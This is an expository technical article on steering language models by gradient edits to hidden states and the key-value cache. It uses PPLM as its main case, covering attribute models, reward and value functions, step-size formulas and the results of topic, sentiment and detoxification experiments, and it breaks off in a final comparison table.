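# Steering language models by gradient edits to their hidden states, guided by attribute models and value functions

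## What is edited, and what guides the edit

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers usually change how a model writes by retraining it, which alters its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Steering instead changes the model's hidden states, the temporary numbers it computes as it predicts each piece of text. The weights stay fixed, so the same model can write cheerfully for one user and soberly for another.

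Gradient-guided steering edits the hidden states using the gradient of a second network, the guiding model, which scores the text in progress. In PPLM (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019, *Plug and Play Language Models*), the guiding model is a small classifier of topic or sentiment. In RE-Control (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*), it is a network that predicts how much reward the finished answer will receive.

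### How a transformer writes a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text x is the product over all the steps:

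p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation. Each layer has two blocks: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the result. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream (*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, 2026). Because the layers only add, anything a steering method adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

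The last hidden state is called the pre-logit state. The output layer multiplies it by a matrix W to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

At every layer, attention computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the newest token's query with the key of each earlier token, and the results determine how much weight each token's value gets. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*).

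### Where an edit can enter

An edit is a vector that the method adds at one of these points, and the choice of point limits which parts of the model's computation the edit can affect.

Editing the pre-logit state has the least direct effect on later tokens. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) writes the next-token distribution under such an edit as softmax(W(z + u) + b), where z is the pre-logit state, u the edit and b a constant. The edit adds Wu to the logits, raising or lowering the score of each vocabulary item. The network has already computed the current token's keys and values, so the edit leaves the cache unchanged and influences later text only through the sampled token. That influence can still be large, since one different word may change the rest of the sentence.

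*Centered Ablation* (2026) proves that removing one direction from the last layer's hidden state is equivalent to adding a bias to the token scores. The direction determines which tokens gain or lose, and the angle between the state and the direction determines how much. A small bias mildly reorders the candidates, but with a large one the same few tokens score highest at every step and the output collapses into repetition. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared steering vectors at different layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Vectors at most of the earlier layers shifted the final state in similar directions, while the vector at the last layer shifted it in a different way.

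An edit in a middle layer has wider effects. Belitsky and colleagues describe these effects spreading upward through all later layers and forward into future tokens. They reach future tokens through the cache, because the later layers compute their keys and values from the altered state. If the method edits every token, the effects accumulate in both directions, and small changes can add up to what Belitsky and colleagues call "oversteering".

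The third option is to edit the cache, which changes the stored representations of earlier tokens but not the tokens themselves. Dathathri and colleagues chose the cache because a transformer's future predictions depend on the past only through it, and they describe the effect as a gradual reinterpretation of the past. To influence the next token, the method must rerun the network on the current token with the edited cache. Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache edits avoid compounding because stored entries pass through no further layers. Their argument covers a single edit made after the prompt. When a method edits the cache at every token, each edit affects the keys and values of the tokens that follow.

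Kong and colleagues express the contrast in two equations. An edit to the pre-logit state appears only in the equation for sampling the current token, whereas an edit to the cache enters the function that computes the next state.

### How a guiding model supplies a direction

A hidden state may hold 4,096 numbers, and almost any change to them will do something. The guiding model narrows the choice. It maps the state h to a single number f(h), say the probability that the text is positive. The gradient of f, written ∇f(h), is a vector as long as h, and each of its entries gives the rate at which f rises as the matching number in h rises. For a small edit u,

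f(h + u) ≈ f(h) + ∇f(h) · u

so among all edits of a given length, the one that points along the gradient raises f the most. A backward pass, the procedure that also trains neural networks, computes all 4,096 entries together. Since the approximation holds only close to h, steering methods take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

The guiding model must be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly enough with the hidden state for a gradient to exist. A person's thumbs-up has no gradient with respect to a hidden state. Neither does the rule that a summary must have fewer than ten words, which Kong and colleagues give as an example of a possible reward, because its value jumps from 0 to 1. A network that has learned to predict whether the summary will obey the rule does have a gradient. No small step leads from the word "cold" to the word "cool", so these methods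 edit the continuous hidden states instead of the words.

The guiding model can be small. In *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which builds on RE-Control, it has about 34 million weights in three layers. The first two layers each output 4,096 numbers, the same size as the last hidden state they start from, and the third outputs one. A linear classifier is simpler. It computes p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a learned vector, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of log p with respect to h is (1 − p)w, which always points along w and shrinks as p approaches 1. The direction also depends on the hidden state if the classifier has more layers or the gradient runs back through the language model's own layers.

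### Fixed vectors and feedback

Most steering methods add a fixed steering vector v to the hidden state, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, and use no guiding model during generation. To find v, researchers commonly run the model on pairs of prompts, one with the desired behaviour and one without, record the hidden states at a chosen layer and average the differences. These methods add the same vector whatever the subject. In an example from Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, a model steered with a happiness vector is asked to comfort Alice, whose dog has died, and calls losing a pet "a very special and joyful occasion".

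Control engineers would call this open-loop steering, because the push does not depend on its own results. In closed-loop steering, each edit depends on the model's current state, and therefore on the text so far. For example, if the goal is positive sentiment in the sentence "The soup was cold, but the waiter kindly replaced it", an open-loop method pushes equally hard after "cold" and after "kindly". Suppose the linear classifier guides the edits instead, and it puts the probability of positive sentiment at 0.2 after "cold" and 0.95 after "kindly". By the formula above, the first gradient is 0.8 times w and the second is 0.05 times w, which is sixteen times smaller.

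*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) argues for using feedback to decide when to steer, because many tokens already agree with the target. Steering those tokens gains little and still moves the hidden states away from those the model met in training. The paper's method uses feedback without a gradient. At each token, it decides whether to apply a fixed vector at a fixed strength. The probability of steering rises with the current shortfall from a target level and with a running average of recent shortfalls, so a sustained shortfall leads to more steering than a brief one. Feedback can also make the steering oscillate or drift, because each edit changes the state that determines the next edit. The paper derives conditions for stability, but only for a linear approximation of how the model responds.

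Papers use these terms differently. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the network's layers as the steps of a control process and describes ordinary steering vectors as a simple feedback controller. The loop runs from layer to layer, and the error it corrects is a difference between average activations over two sets of training prompts. By the definition above, a vector fixed in advance is still open-loop, because nothing in the sentence about the soup can change it.

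### Two factors: plausible text and the wanted attribute

What should the guided model aim at? If a stands for an attribute such as positive sentiment, the target is p(x|a), the distribution of texts that have the attribute. A frozen language model provides only p(x), the distribution of texts in general. The probability that a text is x and also has attribute a can be written in two ways:

p(x) · p(a|x) = p(a) · p(x|a)

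Dividing by p(a) gives Bayes' rule. Since p(a) is the same for every text, it drops out of any comparison between texts, which leaves

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The language model supplies the first factor and keeps the text plausible. An attribute model supplies the second and pulls the text toward the attribute. An example with invented numbers shows why both are needed. Suppose "The soup was cold" has probability 0.006 under the language model and a 0.05 probability of being positive under the attribute model, for a product of 0.0003. "The soup was lovely", with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.95, has a higher product of 0.0019. "Lovely lovely lovely soup" might have the highest attribute probability, 0.99, but if its language-model probability is one in a million, its product is about 1,900 times smaller than that of "The soup was lovely".

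Dathathri and colleagues took this scheme from work on images. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, generated pictures of a chosen class by starting from some image x and updating it over and over:

x ← x + ε₁ ∇log p(x) + ε₂ ∇log p(a|x) + noise

The first gradient moves the image toward one that looks like a generic photograph, the second moves it toward one that an image classifier assigns to the class, and the noise keeps the results varied. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the two gradients add. Without the first term, the procedure can produce "fooling" images, which the classifier labels with high confidence but no person would recognise. The method is called "plug and play" because either part can be swapped. For example, a generator trained on one collection of photographs could produce ballrooms and jail cells once the researchers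 attached a classifier of places.

Bayes' rule gives the two gradients equal weight. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues found that separate multipliers worked better, and PPLM likewise lets the user set the strength of the attribute. With unequal weights, the target is a distribution that counts one factor more heavily than p(x|a) does, by an amount set through tuning.

### Three kinds of model that judge text

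An attribute model assesses a particular property of the text it is given. People's preferences among chatbot answers usually depend on the whole answer, so they require other kinds of evaluators.

| Model | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute model | A text, whole or partial, often through the language model's hidden states | The probability that the text has the attribute |
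| Reward model | A prompt and a finished response | A score for the response |
| Value function | The state part-way through a response | The expected score of the finished response |

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other. In the standard form, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the probability that the judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores for the two responses. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score, such as 5, can't be interpreted by itself.

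Steering requires scoring a response before it is complete, which ordinary reward models do poorly. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models from seven base models and tested how often they picked the better of two responses. They were right 84% to 94% of the time when given the full responses, but only 48% to 60% when given the first half of each, where guessing would give 50%. Adding training terms that tie each intermediate score to the later ones raised accuracy at the halfway point to between 58% and 89% and barely changed accuracy on full responses, so the first halves did contain useful evidence.

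Those extra terms push the reward model toward being a value function, whose output at each token is the average final reward over the ways the response might continue. That average depends on which model writes the rest of the response, so a clumsy opening can have a high value if the model usually recovers from it. In Nikulkov's example, a list of Fibonacci numbers has 10 in place of 8. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

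### Measuring the side effects

Two quantities recur in work on whether steering has damaged the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the next-token distribution after an edit, q, with the original distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they part. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of one half each and the edit makes that 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Because it is differentiable, a steering method can subtract it from the guiding model's score and follow the gradient of the result, which holds the edited model near the original. In PPLM it helps to do the work of the factor p(x).

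The perplexity of a finished text is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Lower values are supposed to indicate more fluent text, but repeating a phrase over and over also lowers perplexity, because the phrase becomes highly predictable. Dathathri and colleagues computed perplexity with a different language model from the one they steered. They noted that other researchers had questioned the measure for open-ended writing, so they also counted distinct word sequences and asked human annotators to rate fluency.

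## The PPLM update: following a classifier's gradient through the language model

Dathathri and colleagues built PPLM around the 345-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Before each new token, PPLM computes how to change the key-value cache to make the desired attribute more likely. It then changes the cache slightly in that direction and samples the token.

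The attribute model can be a bag of words or a discriminator. A bag of words is a list of words on a topic, such as space or politics. A discriminator is a small trained classifier, used for attributes that a word list captures poorly, such as positive sentiment.

### One token, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "The potato", with each word as one token, and the topic is science. The cache, H, holds the keys and values of every token before the newest one. The edit, ΔH, has the same shape as H and starts at zero.

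1. Forward pass. The language model processes the newest token, "potato", while its attention reads from H + ΔH. This gives a pre-logit state and a probability for every possible next token.
2. Attribute score. The attribute model turns these results into log p(a|x), its estimate of the log-probability that the text has the attribute.
3. Backward pass. Starting from that score, the software works back through the attribute model and then through the layers of the language model, until it has the gradient with respect to each number in the cache. The language model's weights take part in the calculation but do not change.
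4. Edit. PPLM adds a small step along the gradient to ΔH.
5. Second forward pass. The language model processes "potato" again with the finished edit, which gives a new next-token distribution.
6. Sampling. The software draws the next token from the ten most probable candidates.

Steps 1 to 4 run 3 to 10 times for each token, with a new gradient each time. To help keep the text fluent, the procedure also adds a KL penalty to the attribute score before the backward pass and mixes the edited distribution with the original one before sampling the token.

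Each edit also affects later tokens. In the released code, Uber's *run_pplm.py* (2019), the model keeps using the edited cache and appends the newest token's keys and values to it. For the next token, the code initializes a new ΔH at zero, updates it, and adds it to the cache, which still contains the earlier edits.

Unlike the image method that inspired it, PPLM never revises text it has already generated, so it cannot fix a bad opening. It also adds no noise to the edit, so all the randomness comes from the draw in step 6. PPLM only approximates sampling from p(x|a).

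### Why the edit goes into the cache

Dathathri and colleagues chose the cache because past tokens affect later predictions only through it. Once the software has drawn a token, it can discard every other activation. *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), by three of the PPLM researchers, Madotto, Molino and Liu, gives a related practical reason, which is that the method has to update and carry forward only the keys and values.

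For example, after PPLM edits the stored keys and values for "potato", later tokens may receive less information about the potato as a side dish and more about it as a crop that people study.

The cache also gives the gradient many more numbers to change than the pre-logit state, which has only 1,024. This version of GPT-2 has 24 layers, and every layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each per token, so each token adds 49,152 numbers to the cache.

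When PPLM steers with a bag of words, it edits only the cache entries of the five most recent tokens. Dathathri and colleagues report that this window gave more fluent passages and took less computation than editing the whole past. Because the window moves forward as the text grows, PPLM edits each token's entries during at most five generation steps. With a discriminator, PPLM edits the entire cache.

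The released code does not match this description. The mask in Uber's script lets the gradient through at the first five positions of the cache instead of the last five. Once the text is longer than five tokens, every edit falls on a start marker and the opening words of the prompt, and the same entries change repeatedly. Later tokens can attend to those positions, so the edits still have an effect. It is unclear whether the published experiments used this mask. If they did, the finding about fluency applies to a different window from the one the paper describes.

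### How long each step is

The edit in step 4 follows the formula

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH) with respect to ΔH, ‖g‖ is its length, α is the step size and γ is an exponent that controls how far the length of the gradient matters. PPLM computes a separate ‖g‖ for each layer of the language model.

With γ = 0 the division has no effect, and the step is α times the gradient. With γ = 1 the step in every layer has length α, and the gradient determines only its direction. Ten repetitions with α = 0.03 can then move each layer's part of the cache by at most 0.3. An example command in the released script uses 30 repetitions with α = 0.01, which gives the same limit. The shorter steps follow a changing gradient more closely but need three times as many backward passes.

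For topics, Dathathri and colleagues set γ to 1.5. Without another change, weaker gradients would then give longer steps. A gradient of length 4 would give a step of 4α/4^1.5 = 0.5α, while a gradient of length 1 would give a step of α. They therefore replace ‖g‖ in the denominator with the greatest gradient length so far in the passage. If that is 4, the two steps become 0.5α and 0.125α, and the weaker gradient gives the shorter step. They do this because they want a topic word to appear at least once in a passage but not at every token.

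These are the settings that Dathathri and colleagues list for their experiments:

| Setting | Topic (bag of words) | Sentiment (discriminator) | Toxicity (discriminator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exponent γ | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Repetitions per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Part of the cache edited | Five most recent tokens | All of it | All of it |
| Length in the denominator | Greatest so far | Current | Current |
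| Samples to choose from | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The step size and the number of repetitions both control the strength of steering. A step size of zero leaves the original model unchanged. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021), a thesis on controlling chatbots, varies the number of repetitions according to how strongly the reply should show the attribute.

### A list of words as the attribute model

The bag of words needs no training. If the list contains the words w₁ to w_k, its score is

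log p(a|x) = log [p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(w_k)]

where each p(w) is the probability that the language model gives to w as the next token. The list for space has 18 words, among them "planet", "orbit" and "comet". Because the score covers single tokens, the released script drops any listed word that GPT-2 splits into several pieces. A rare technical term may therefore have no influence at all, even though the user put it on the list.

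The sum is the probability that the next token is a listed word. It doesn't measure whether the text so far is about the topic, although the notation p(a|x) suggests that it does. Even a passage entirely about comets gets a low score wherever the next word is almost certain to be "the".

An example with a three-token vocabulary shows what the gradient does. It edits the pre-logit state z instead of the cache to keep the arithmetic short. The output layer's weight rows are (1, 0) for token 1, (0, 1) for token 2 and (−1, −1) for token 3. A token's score is the dot product of its row with z. At z = (0, 0), all three scores are 0, so each token has a probability of 0.333. The bag of words contains only token 1.

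For any bag, the gradient of the log-sum with respect to z is

(mean row inside the bag) − (mean row over the whole vocabulary)

where both means weight each row by its token's current probability. Inside the bag, the mean is (1, 0). Over all three tokens, it is (0, 0), because the rows cancel. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and one step of size 1 moves the state to z = (1, 0). The scores are now 1, 0 and −1, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. One step has doubled the probability of the listed token.

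Token 2 is now the main competitor, so the second gradient points away from it as well as toward token 1. The overall mean row has moved to (0.575, 0.155), which makes the gradient (0.425, −0.155) and reduces its length from 1 to 0.452. A second step of size 1 would raise token 1 to 0.785 with γ = 0, and to 0.884 with γ = 1, which keeps the step at its full length.

With the normalization used for topics, Dathathri and colleagues expected smaller steps where a listed word was unlikely to appear. In the example, the opposite happens because the gradient is longest when the listed token is least likely. The formula alone therefore doesn't guarantee the expected behavior, but it may still occur in practice because the gradient must also pass through the network's layers to reach the cache, and their sensitivity varies with the context.

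An edit can also raise the scores of words outside the list. The edit (1, 0) would add 0.8 to the score of an unlisted token with the row (0.8, 0.1), because that row points in nearly the same direction as the listed token's row. An edit to the cache affects the scores less directly, but it can favour related words in the same way. In a sample that Dathathri and colleagues steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". Adding a bonus directly to the listed words' scores would not have favoured either of those earlier words.

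One weakness of the update is that the gradient favors listed words that are already likely, because the mean in the same formula weights the bag's words by their current probability. If "sport" has a probability of 0.009 and "classify" has 0.001, then "sport" supplies 90% of the mean. Raising the probability of "sport" increases its share at the next step.

The ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* (2022) found this pattern with a bag of 50 words from a machine-learning glossary. The text drifted toward "feature" and "dataset", the commonest words on the list. As a check, the researchers used a bag of only four words, "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", with an empty prompt, and most of the resulting text was about sport. They then gave each word a weight v:

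log p(a|x) = log [v₁p(w₁) + v₂p(w₂) + … + v_k p(w_k)]

In the example with "sport" and "classify", a weight of 9 on "classify" would make the two pulls equal. Weighting the rarer words more heavily did bring the samples closer to technical writing, though the evidence is a handful of examples and the researchers call the remedy naive. The choice of words still matters, because a word like "feature" has many uses outside machine learning and no weight can specify which one the user meant.

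### A trained classifier as the attribute model

Sentiment rarely depends on single words. "Not bad at all" contains "bad", and a review can be harsh without using a negative adjective. For such attributes, PPLM uses a discriminator with one linear layer. It averages the pre-logit states of all the tokens in a text into one vector of 1,024 numbers, then computes a score for each class. Each class needs 1,024 weights and one constant, so the five-class sentiment discriminator has about 5,000 parameters, compared with 345 million in the language model.

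The researchers trained the layer to predict each labelled sentence's label from the average of the frozen language model's hidden states for that sentence. For sentiment, they used movie reviews.

Such a small classifier can be fairly accurate, depending on the attribute. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on Reddit conversations, and tested classifiers of the same design on new sentences. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier. The single-layer classifier scored 90.7 on news topics, compared with 95.4 for the best system of the time, and 47.0 on five-way sentiment, compared with 55.5. The sentiment classifier scored 77.7 on its own training sentences, so much of what it had learned did not carry over to new text, but PPLM still follows the gradient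 of everything it learned.

### Why the classifier needs a look at the next token

A bag of words scores the next-token distribution, which an edit to the cache changes directly, whereas the discriminator scores the words of a text, and an edit can't change words already written. Suppose the text is "The soup was". If the gradient ran through the pre-logit state of "was", an edit might raise the score just by changing how the network represents "was", without making a favourable next word more likely.

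Dathathri and colleagues therefore use the discriminator to score the text with its next token included, and they optimize the edit for that one token. The edit affects the score by changing the next-token distribution. That distribution determines the token, and the token produces a new pre-logit state, which enters the average that the discriminator takes as input.

Gradients cannot pass through sampling, because a draw yields either "cold" or "lovely", with nothing in between. If an edit raises the probability of "lovely" from 0.30 to 0.31, the draw will usually be the same as before, and the score will not change.

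Dathathri and colleagues considered several ways around this. Always choosing the token the discriminator scores highest would reduce the variety of the text and might make it degenerate. The REINFORCE algorithm estimates a gradient from the scores of sampled tokens, and the Gumbel-softmax trick replaces sampling with a smooth random approximation, but they expected both to converge slowly. They instead skip sampling and feed the whole distribution forward.

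A language model begins by looking up an embedding for each token, the vector that represents it at the input. PPLM gives the model a blend of all the embeddings, weighted by probability:

e = Σ p̃(v) E(v)

Here p̃(v) is the probability of token v after the edit, E(v) is the token's embedding, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If "cold" has a probability of 0.7 and "lovely" has 0.3, the blend e is 0.7 times the embedding of "cold" plus 0.3 times that of "lovely". Shifting a little probability from one word to the other changes e slightly, so the discriminator's score has a gradient with respect to the cache.

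The drawback is that PPLM's estimate is biased. It computes the score of the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings, rather than the average score over the tokens that the model might draw. Suppose that "cold" and "lovely" each have a probability of one half and would lead to scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The average score is 0.5. But the point halfway between their embeddings corresponds to no word, and the language model was never trained on it, so the score there could be 0.2 or 0.7. The two quantities would be equal if the score were a linear function of the embedding, but it isn't. The difference also shrinks as one token takes nearly all the probability, so the estimate should be better where the next word is predictable.

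Uber's script runs the blended token through the language model with an unedited cache and treats the states of all earlier tokens as constants. An edit can then raise the discriminator's score only by changing the next token's probabilities. Changing the model's representation of earlier tokens has no effect on the score unless it also changes those probabilities.

Averaging reduces the new token's influence as the text gets longer. After 50 tokens, the blended token contributes about 2% of the average, so the discriminator's gradient is small. With γ = 1, dividing the gradient by its length restores the step size to α. The script looks one token ahead by default, but it can look further by feeding each blended token's distribution forward in turn. Each additional token would require another forward pass, and its distribution would be computed from a blended token rather than a real one.

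### Avoiding and combining attributes

PPLM steers away from an attribute by following the gradient in the opposite direction. Dathathri and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on toxic comments. The released script combines attributes by adding their log-probabilities before the backward pass, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities as if the attributes were independent.

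Two separate word lists therefore behave differently from one merged list. With a merged list of politics and space words, the score rises if either topic becomes more likely, and the more common words dominate, as "sport" did. With two lists, the score is log S₁ + log S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are the total probabilities of the words on each list. Each list contributes its own gradient, so a common topic does not overwhelm a rare one. The script also accepts word lists together with a discriminator, but it prints a warning that the combination is "not optimized".

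### Choosing among finished samples

An attribute model can also guide the output without any gradient. PPLM generates several samples from the same prompt, the attribute model scores each one in a forward pass, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-N sampling with the attribute model as the reward model. Ranking needs no access to the cache and also works on the unsteered model, so researchers can test ranking and editing separately or together.

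Dathathri and colleagues generated ten samples at a time and kept the best one for sentiment or the best three for topics. Before choosing, they threw out samples that repeated too many word sequences, because a high attribute score does not rule out repetitive text.

Ranking can only choose among texts the model has generated. If one in five texts from the unsteered model has the attribute, ten samples will include at least one 89% of the time. If the share is one in a thousand, the chance is about 1%. In their 2019 article, Madotto and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which a program generates sentences until one is about politics, and point out that the wait may grow exponentially. Editing the cache shifts the probabilities toward the attribute at every token, so more of the samples have it before ranking begins.

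Comparisons between steering methods have to allow for this extra selection, since a method judged on the best of ten responses will look better than one judged on a single response. In the DialoGPT experiments, Madotto and colleagues drew ten responses from every method, including the unsteered model, and ranked them all with the attribute model.

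## What PPLM achieved in experiments

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM in 2019 on a GPT-2 model that is tiny by current standards, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The study's design remains more relevant because it measured the effect of the gradient edits separately from the effect of choosing among finished samples.

### Gradients and ranking, tested separately

The study had four conditions. GPT-2 wrote either with or without gradient edits to its cache, and the researchers either took a single sample or generated ten and kept those that the attribute model ranked highest.

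The topic experiments paired seven word lists with 20 bland openings, such as "The issue focused on", and produced 420 texts per condition. The sentiment experiments used 15 openings, such as "The potato", and produced 90 texts per condition. Annotators compared the texts two at a time, without knowing which condition each came from, and could answer that both or neither had the attribute. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. Annotators also rated the fluency of each text from 1 to 5.

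| Condition | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, gradient edits alone raised the share of on-topic texts by 35.8 percentage points, while ranking alone raised it by 4.7, from 11.1% to 15.8%. The ranking was less selective than for sentiment because the researchers kept three texts out of ten instead of one. Ten samples from the unchanged model contain about one on-topic text, so even with a perfect ranking, only about 37% of the kept texts would be on topic. The actual share was less than half that, which suggests that the bag-of-words score was also poor at identifying on-topic texts.

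On sentiment, ranking alone did as well as gradients alone. The gap between them amounts to fewer than two texts out of 90. Using both did far better than using either. The averages hide a large difference between positive and negative text, though, and a third classifier, for clickbait, gave results like those for negative text:

| Condition | Positive | Negative | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 3.7% | 34.8% | 36.3% |
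| Ranking only | 28.1% | 54.8% | 48.9% |
| Gradients only | 41.5% | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Gradients and ranking | 74.8% | 72.6% | 60.7% |

Without steering, only 3.7% of samples were positive. At that rate, ten independent samples include at least one positive text about 31% of the time. Ranking the samples yielded a positive text 28.1% of the time, close to that limit. The gradients helped by making positive texts more common.

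The results in the other two columns, negative text and clickbait, are harder to explain. About a third of the unchanged model's texts were already negative or clickbait, and gradients alone hardly changed that share. Yet adding gradients to ranking raised the score by 18 points for negative text and 12 for clickbait. The edits may have made the texts more uneven, with some strongly negative and others garbled, which would leave the average the same but improve the best of ten. The study did not test this directly, but the fluency ratings are consistent with it. For negative text, they fell from 3.67 to 2.84 with gradients alone and recovered to 3.24 once the researchers also filtered and ranked the samples.

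Perplexity did not reflect the loss of fluency. Across both sentiments, it averaged 41.8 with gradient edits alone and 42.1 for the unchanged model, although human raters scored the edited model's fluency three quarters of a point lower.

The same attribute model steers and ranks the text, so success needs a separate measure. Dathathri and colleagues ran the sentiment texts through another classifier, trained on a different set of movie reviews. It assigned the intended sentiment to 52.2% of the unchanged model's texts, 62.2% with ranking, 64.4% with gradients and 78.8% with both. The human annotators' ratings show a similar pattern with larger gaps, probably because the annotators could answer "neither", whereas this classifier had to call every text positive or negative.

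PPLM's success varied widely by topic. With gradients and ranking together, 69.4% of the politics texts and 64.4% of the computer texts were on topic, but only 27.2% of the military texts were. The military list has well over a hundred words, including "company", "major" and "leave". PPLM's gradient favours listed words that are already likely, so it may have made everyday uses of those words more common. That can't fully explain the low military score, because the computer list also contains common words, such as "home" and "table".

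The researchers also tried openings that clash with the attribute, doubling or tripling the usual step size to compensate. When steered toward positive sentiment, GPT-2 continued "My dog died" with a tribute to a dog that had lived to 92 and was now in heaven. The researchers showed such samples but did not have annotators score them.

### Rivals in the original study

Dathathri and colleagues also compared PPLM, using both gradients and ranking, with models that other groups had trained for control. The largest was CTRL, which has 1.6 billion weights and was trained to write according to codes such as "Politics". On the five topics for which CTRL had a matching code, PPLM scored 56.0% and CTRL 50.0%. On sentiment, CTRL scored 76.7% and PPLM 70.0%. CTRL's fluency ratings were slightly higher on both tasks.

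That is a good result for a method that uses a much smaller model and doesn't change its weights. But PPLM benefited from selecting among ten samples, while CTRL generated one text per opening.

A version of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on human judgments of positivity scored only 13.3%, against 84.4% for PPLM. PPLM's score varies between comparisons partly because annotators judged the texts in pairs, so a text's rating could depend on the text it was paired with.

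### Removing toxic language

For detoxification, PPLM moved the hidden states against the gradient of a toxicity classifier. It did not rank the generated samples, so any effect came from the edits and the accompanying fluency controls.

The researchers first tested PPLM on adversarial prompts, which are near-nonsense strings, found by automated search, that reliably make GPT-2 write racist text. Four volunteers labelled 50 continuations of each of ten such prompts. PPLM reduced the number of toxic continuations from 318 out of 500 (63.6%) without steering to 23 (4.6%).

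The fall is far too large to be due to chance, but adversarial prompts may be easy to disrupt. The search tunes each string to the exact behaviour of the unedited model, so almost any sizeable change to the cache might weaken it. The study did not test a random edit of the same size, which would have been a useful control.

Ordinary prompts gave a much weaker result. The volunteers labelled 50 continuations of each of three words:

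| Prompt | Toxic before | Toxic with PPLM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 10% | 6% | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 12% | 4% | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 8% | 10% | 0.36 |

None of the changes is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. In total, the number of toxic texts fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, a difference that chance could easily produce. Dathathri and colleagues wrote that the method works well on both kinds of prompt, but their data support this only for adversarial prompts.

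### Two toxicity tests that disagree

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They split each of 100,000 sentences from the web in half, had language models continue the first halves, and scored the continuations from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they recorded the highest score and whether any continuation reached 0.5.

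PPLM reduced toxicity the most among the five detoxification methods compared. On non-toxic prompts, the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations averaged 0.51 for unchanged GPT-2 and 0.32 with PPLM, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 17%. On toxic prompts, that share fell from 88% to 49%. The next best method, further training on non-toxic text, reduced it to 59%.

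Because PPLM was so slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt from it, against 25 from every other method, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic one. With 25 draws, unchanged GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation of a non-toxic prompt 48% of the time. If every continuation across these prompts were equally likely to be toxic, 10 draws would include a toxic one 23% of the time. Prompts differ in how risky they are, so the true figure for 10 draws is higher. PPLM's 17% therefore probably reflects some real improvement, but much less than the drop from 48% suggests.

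PPLM also sampled from only the ten most likely tokens at each step. The other methods used nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens that covers 90% of the probability and so can include rarer words. PPLM steered a larger GPT-2 than the other methods did, but the difference in size probably mattered little, since the two models were about equally toxic without steering.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, removed the difference in sample counts. They drew 25 continuations from every method, all with nucleus sampling, and steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. PPLM then had almost no effect:

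| Study and method | Draws per prompt | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues: unchanged | 25 | 0.51 | 48% |
| Gehman and colleagues: PPLM | 10 | 0.32 | 17% |
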